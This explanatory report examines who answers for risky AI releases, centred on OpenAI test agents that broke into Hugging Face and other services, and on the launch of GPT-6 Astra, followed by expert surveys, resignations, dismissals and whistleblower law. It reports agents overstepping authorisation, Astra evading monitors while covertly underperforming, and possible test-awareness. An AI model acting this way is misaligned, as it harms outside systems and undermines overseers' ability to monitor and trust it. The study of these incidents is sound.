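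The agents' written reasoning also contained warnings. One agent described the activity as "arguably unauthorized" but still considered continuing, while a few others refused to take part. OpenAI had software that scans such reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

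Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported OpenAI's explanation that it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called closely tracking agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI's explanation is also weak because a hacking test with safeguards removed is an obvious candidate for a high-risk workload.

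OpenAI announced its role soon after learning of it, but it learned late. Agents were still active inside OpenAI's network from 13 to 19 July, after Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems. OpenAI took longer to explain what had happened. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described industry pressure for a fuller account. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services without permission. It published the full report five weeks after its first announcement. Some delay was reasonable, because publishing details of unfixed security flaws could have helped other attackers.

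Regulators had few ways to intervene. No official had to approve the tests, and no regulator was monitoring them. California's SB 53 and New York's similar rule probably required a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI, and the company told the public before any reporting deadline would have passed. The European Commission could not fine AI model providers until August, and its rules were better suited to models on the market than to internal prototypes.

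Police could investigate the break-in as a crime. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Delangue later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. If so, prosecution would be difficult, because American computer-crime law mostly concerns intentional access. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment. Hugging Face could still sue for its losses without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack.

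So far OpenAI has responded mainly by explaining itself and changing its practices. It now has clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the internal review, but it also oversees the company's safety practices, so it was partly reviewing its own work. The security company CrowdStrike helped check what the agents had done, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied why the models misbehaved. As OpenAI describes it, their work did not include deciding which managers should have acted on the sightings in May. OpenAI's summary mentions "an internal team" and "the leaders responsible" for the July response, but does not name them.

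### How OpenAI rated and released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was still investigating the attack when it had to decide how to handle GPT-6 Astra, a different model with even stronger hacking abilities. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

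On 18 August OpenAI wrote that Astra "may meet" the threshold for Critical risk. Forlini reported that day that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but the company did not confirm that rating until 1 September.

The evidence for the higher rating was strong but mixed. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, and turned them into working attacks with almost no human help. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still chose the higher rating, which required stronger safeguards.

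After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI, this included some of Astra's training. The company did not restart its largest planned run, which was for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. Forlini reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The pause delayed OpenAI's work, but it does not show that the company would have held Astra back for much longer if its rivals had been about to release something similar.

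OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after first saying that the model might be Critical. According to the system card, "OpenAI leadership" made the final decision following a recommendation by the Safety Advisory Group, but the card does not specify whether the chief executive or a designate made that decision.

OpenAI based its case for releasing Astra on several kinds of evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack to test whether models would try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Four private companies looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

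No single protection was enough. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with the same 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would get past the model's refusals is

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

OpenAI therefore added programs that scan for misuse, limits on suspicious accounts, and monitoring that can interrupt the model if it does something unauthorised. The company acknowledges that the monitoring can miss bad behaviour or react too late, and that it cannot stop the model automatically for some kinds of access.

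OpenAI also acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose and hide it, software that read only its reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time on one test, but caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. In the system card, OpenAI writes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This undermines the safety case because a model that could do badly on purpose might look less dangerous in tests than it is.

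The UK AI Security Institute, one of the main outside checks, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not have time to finish testing whether the model would do so while working as an agent. OpenAI released Astra without those results. It could have waited for them, or kept access limited to the first group of organisations until the institute finished.

OpenAI responds that the worrying results came mostly from tests where people had told Astra to evade monitoring. Without such instructions, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also believes that its public safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack even before it strengthened them for Astra. It argues that models like Astra can help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Withholding the model would also have had drawbacks, especially if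 other developers were close to similar abilities.

Transformer, a publication about AI, described Astra as a dangerously powerful model that researchers can't understand or confidently control. It said Astra may behave well because it knows it is being tested. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the improved behaviour could be a warning sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted part of the concern, writing that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*.

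The critics are right that the zero in OpenAI's test is weak reassurance on its own. Astra attacked outside targets in the UK institute's simulated exercises, so a small change in the setting may matter a great deal. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of such limits, adding that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Anyone who judged the launch by the original version had a less complete account.

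But the critics have not shown that OpenAI should have refused to release Astra at all. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public and did worse on many of the same tests, although it was less capable and easier to monitor. The best objection is narrower: OpenAI knew that an important outside check was unfinished, and it has not explained in its published documents why the launch could not wait.

### The cases side by side

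| Case | Decision | Warning | Check | Result | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Test with one operator per car | A manager's email five days earlier | The operator; little state oversight | A pedestrian died | The operator, in a criminal court; Uber settled with relatives |
| Tesla, 2019 | Allow Autopilot on unsuitable roads | The safety board's 2017 recommendation | The driver | One person died and another was badly injured | The driver settled; a jury made Tesla pay damages |
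| GPT-4o, 2025 | Release an update | Testers felt something was off | Tests, a user trial and the testers | OpenAI withdrew it within days | OpenAI admitted a mistake but named nobody |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Test models with reduced safeguards | A team saw unauthorised activity in May | Monitoring that did not cover the tests | Agents broke into other companies' systems | OpenAI published a report but named nobody |
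| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Release a Critical model in stages | OpenAI found it harder to monitor | The advisory group and outside evaluators | Public launch, with the strongest cyber abilities restricted | OpenAI published its reasons; nobody outside had to approve them |

Miller, the GPT-4o testers and the team that saw the agents in May all had useful information, but none of them made the final decision. Better tests would not have been enough in these cases unless somebody had also passed on the concern or given it more weight. Astra is different because the leadership apparently had the main warning in writing and judged that the safeguards were good enough. If the model later causes serious harm, it will be hard for them to argue that they weren't warned.

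Criminal courts punished only Vasquez, who had less control over the test programme than anyone who designed it. Civil courts can hold companies liable more easily, as the Tesla verdict shows, but only if someone suffers a loss, sues and can prove what happened.

### What is missing from the public record

Like accident inquiries, most of these cases start from something that went wrong. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o decision after users complained, without saying how many earlier updates had made testers uneasy but caused no trouble. Outsiders also rarely hear when a company delays a launch because an engineer objected. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception, and a company has more reason to publicise such a decision than one in which it overruled its staff.

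Companies also control most of the evidence. In the Benavides case, Tesla said for years that it could not find important data from the crash. According to The Washington Post, an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Someone harmed by an AI model may have no such device to examine, because the records are usually on the developer's servers.

Outsiders could compare OpenAI's account of the July attack with Hugging Face's records. Forlini noted that by late July Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added only seven bullet points to its first statement. But Hugging Face could not know what OpenAI's staff had seen in May or whom they had told. For Astra, outsiders have only a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI has good reason to withhold details that would help attackers, but it could still publish who approved the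 release, what objections they received and how they answered them.

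## What experts and employees say about who should answer

Companies rarely publish the objections they received before a release, so outsiders depend on experts, who can explain whom they hold responsible, and employees, who can describe what happens when somebody raises a concern.

### What 272 experts answered

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists who should deal with 24 risks, from discrimination and scams to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

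Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to the field. The researchers found them through their own database, recommendations from other experts, a public form and professional networks. The experts came from 37 countries, but about 79% were in Europe or North America, and only nine worked for a frontier AI company. Each rated only the risks they knew about.

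The scale for responsibility ran from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible".

| Group | Typical median rating |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | 4 to 5 for nearly all risks |
| Governance bodies, such as governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4 to 5 for most risks |
| Deployers | Moderate to high for many risks |
| Users | Moderate, though the study also describes some ratings as high |
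| Affected people who may not use AI themselves | 2 to 3 for most risks |

Developers and governance bodies both scored near the top, so the panel did not treat responsibility as a fixed sum. Medians alone could hide two camps, one blaming developers and the other blaming regulators, but that is unlikely where the panel agreed closely. Suppose the developers' median for a risk was 5 and at least 90% of the experts were within one point of it. Then at least 90% rated developers 4 or 5. If the governance bodies' median was 4 or more, at least half rated those bodies 4 or 5. Provided the same people answered both questions, at least

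90% + 50% − 100% = 40%

of them gave both groups a high rating. This fits Goodin's view that two parties can each be fully responsible, and the nuclear rule that a regulator's duty does not reduce the operator's.

One expert disagreed, comparing AI to a knife and arguing that if we hold the manufacturer more responsible than the user for knife crime, manufacturers will eventually make only blunt knives. The comparison works better for a model whose weights anyone can download than for one that runs on the developer's own servers, because a developer can monitor and withdraw its own service, which a knife maker cannot do with knives it has sold.

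The experts' agreement does not prove that developers have a duty. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and did not ask about each separately. An expert might therefore give a developer a 5 because it is the only party able to fix a problem. That ability is a reason to give the developer a duty, but it does not show that the developer already has one. Industries can also be wrong about their duties, as tugboat owners were about radios in *The T.J. Hooper*.

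The panel was also probably more worried than most people who know about AI. Some members nominated themselves, and on average the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. Still, these experts offer little support for a developer that wants to leave safety to its customers or the public.

The experts rated broad risks and groups, so their ratings do not show who inside a company should refuse a particular release. They placed most responsibility on developers and governments, but Saeri and colleagues warn that competition could weaken both together, since a developer in a race has reason to hurry and to press officials for looser rules. Competition would then be a common cause of failure in both groups.

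### What stops workers from acting

Older studies of software workers suggest that many notice problems they feel unable to fix. For *It's about Power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software workers and interviewed 21. The workers' concerns included military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising, and ranged from single bugs to whether their industry should exist. They raised these concerns with colleagues and managers, and some refused work or left. But they often lacked the power to act on their concerns, because the company's incentives worked against them or they could not afford to risk their jobs.

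Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023) and found a different obstacle. Many of the engineers thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer. Those who built one component often left possible harms for people earlier or later in the chain to address. This is the "someone competent will check it" argument, which is especially tempting when the next person works for another company.

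Employees whose job is to raise concerns can still have little power. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for AI ethics. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and they took a personal risk when they raised problems. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from colleagues they had learned to work with.

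These studies are small, predate the current models and mostly concern ordinary technology companies, so they cannot show how common such obstacles are at frontier developers. More recently, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to three former OpenAI researchers, 394 of the company's employees signed it. This is good evidence that many staff are worried about the speed of progress, but weaker evidence that any of them would object to a particular launch, since signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone.

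A company could learn more from an anonymous survey like the one Boeing used to ask its authorised representatives about undue pressure. It could ask safety staff whether they had held back an objection in the past year, who they would have raised it with, and why they didn't.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a post quoted in Hopkins's *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026), he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had more than 100 million views within days. It also led three US senators with very different views on AI to back the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation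 reaches congress* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended (alignment), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His reply may be stronger evidence than the resignation, because he still worked for the company and had little to gain by agreeing. But he also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Both men mainly criticised where the companies are heading, so their statements do not show that Anthropic should have held back any model it had released.

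David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI is more directly about releases. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, the documents outsiders rely on most. He resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

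Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported Robinson's view that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. According to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a summary of Robinson's essay by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. He wanted companies to borrow methods from those industries, and to find ways to make sure models behave safely when nobody is watching before building much stronger ones. He concluded that the pressure to do so would have to come from outside.

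The same summary describes a failure that occurred after OpenAI tightened its security following the Hugging Face attack. A monitoring system raised an alarm during a training run but did not stop the model, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for such alarms already applied, staff either broke it or wrongly decided that the alarm was false. If the rule did not yet apply, OpenAI may have written it because of delays like this one.

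OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). It can point, for example, to the two-week pause in training and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The company does sometimes slow down, then, but Robinson could still be right that it usually finds problems only after something has gone wrong. His account of the alarm is easier to check, since OpenAI must have a record of when the alarm sounded and when the run ended. "Broken" is a judgement about a whole company, and a colleague in another team could honestly disagree.

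### Three dismissals

On 1 October, two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had been posting regularly about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) noted that the company did not reveal what the information was.

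The researchers gave their side a week later in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They describe three quite different cases:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The letter explains that OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation while the work was going on, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
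- Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says he consulted his managers, had the support of senior people and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

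All three safety researchers fired by OpenAI deny leaking a story about its research to the press. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni says he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). He believes the company put its short-term interests before safety.

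OpenAI said on 9 October that its dismissals of the three AI safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its work required a high degree of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

Much of the dispute is about whether the policies were clear. Comparing the written rules from August and September with the messages the researchers sent could probably settle that. OpenAI has good reason to protect some information, and an employee cannot safely decide alone what every outsider may see. But OpenAI has given the public no evidence against the researchers, whose own account is more specific, though hardly impartial. The board's Safety and Security Committee could have someone independent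 make the comparison and publish a finding without revealing confidential information.

The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right about all three. Someone who does not know what the researchers did wrong cannot tell how to avoid doing the same. In the volunteer's dilemma, ten engineers who would each lose a tenth as much by speaking as from a bad release all stay silent 7.7% of the time. If the dismissals triple what each expects to lose by speaking, the chance becomes

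0.3^(10/9) ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also feared that the company would use their case as a reason to end its work with METR. So far it has not, and in November it chose METR as one of the groups for its embedded assessments.

### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Insiders such as Robinson and Korbak know things that no auditor has yet seen. But employees who speak publicly are not a random sample, so their number is a poor guide to how many colleagues agree with them. Two public resignations would suggest about four alarmed employees if half of those alarmed resign publicly, but about a hundred if only one in fifty does.

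Employees' silence is also hard to interpret. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers. People who have earned that much can afford to resign. Less senior staff may share their concerns but need the salary, and anyone whose shares are still gaining value has a financial incentive to believe that all is well.

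Some critics distrust both AI companies and the people who warn about AI. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports the suspicion that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies would preserve their lead. Critics also point out that many outside safety groups employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties are a reason to check claims by evaluators such as METR against other evidence, but a weaker reason to doubt Coxon and Robinson, who gave up their jobs to criticise their employers.

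### What the law protects

An employee who thinks a release is dangerous can object internally, report it to officials, tell others outside the company, refuse to take part, resign, or stay and keep working. The table summarises the main protections in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

| Step | What the law protects | Where the protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| Object inside | Safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to a manager, or to a colleague who can investigate it | Other staff generally need to suspect a breach of the law |
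| Report to officials | The same staff, if they go to the state attorney general or a federal authority | The same |
| Tell an evaluator or journalist | Little | Neither is on the list of protected recipients |
| Refuse to take part | Refusing to break the law | A dangerous release can be legal |
| Resign | Reports to officials, whatever a contract says | Other promises of confidentiality can still bind the person |

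SB 53 protects employees who report safety concerns if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for these reports.

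An engineer who works on speed or cost might discover the same danger but fall outside this part of the law. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but it mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies complained about this limit because much of what worried them was not yet illegal. An employee who refuses to work on a release faces the same limit. New York's general whistleblower law goes further and can protect someone who refuses because they reasonably believe an activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

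SB 53 would probably give the three dismissed researchers little help on the facts they describe. METR is neither an official body nor part of OpenAI, and Wang's report was about her access to an email account. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they could show that they had also warned managers about a catastrophic danger and that these warnings contributed to their dismissal. Legislators could close part of the gap by adding approved evaluators to the list of people employees may tell, with rules to keep dangerous details secret.

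Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They can protect a worker who goes to the press if officials failed to act on an earlier report or if the danger to the public is imminent.

Resigning does not free an employee to disclose everything. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit papers said departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after Vox reported it. Former employees must still protect trade secrets, so they may be free to call a release reckless but not to publish the test results that would prove it.

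### Leaving or staying

In an essay of 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. The case for leaving is strongest for people whose work makes models more capable. If they think the race itself is reckless, they add to the danger they fear every month they stay. Leaving also deprives the company of someone it can't easily replace, and it makes a warning more credible because the person has given up a job to make it. Safety staff who stay can reassure customers and officials even when executives ignore their advice, much as QinetiQ's approval made the Nimrod look safer than it was.

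The best argument for staying at an AI company is that somebody will review the next release, and it should be someone who cares whether it is safe. Economist Albert Hirschman warned in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an organisation can decline faster when the members who care most about quality leave first, because it loses its best critics. Former employees can still criticise a launch, but they no longer see the test results beforehand. Researchers at the leading companies also have unusual influence now. International Business Times reports that they have pushed executives towards stronger safety measures, and links their pressure to the OpenAI president's decision to drop plans to spend another $25 million on politics.

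How much good someone does by staying depends on who would replace them. If a reviewer finds six of every ten serious faults and a replacement would find five, the reviewer catches one more in ten by staying. That may be worth doing if managers act on the findings. If they don't, catching the extra fault changes nothing, and the reviewer helps make weak oversight look effective.

Coxon and someone in Robinson's old job could therefore reach different answers even if they agree about the danger. A pretraining researcher who thinks progress is too fast has little reason to keep speeding it up. A safety reviewer who can see the evidence and has real power over the launch has good reason to stay. Reviewers could test whether their power is real by checking whether any of their last few serious objections changed a decision.

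People who stay may also get used to things that would once have made them leave, as NASA's managers got used to damaged O-rings. They could write down in advance what would make them resign, such as a launch that goes ahead despite an unanswered written warning of mass harm, and show it to a trusted colleague. An employee who resigns for such a reason should first report the problem to someone with the power to act on it. Otherwise the company loses the person who knew about the problem, and the next reviewer may have to discover it again.
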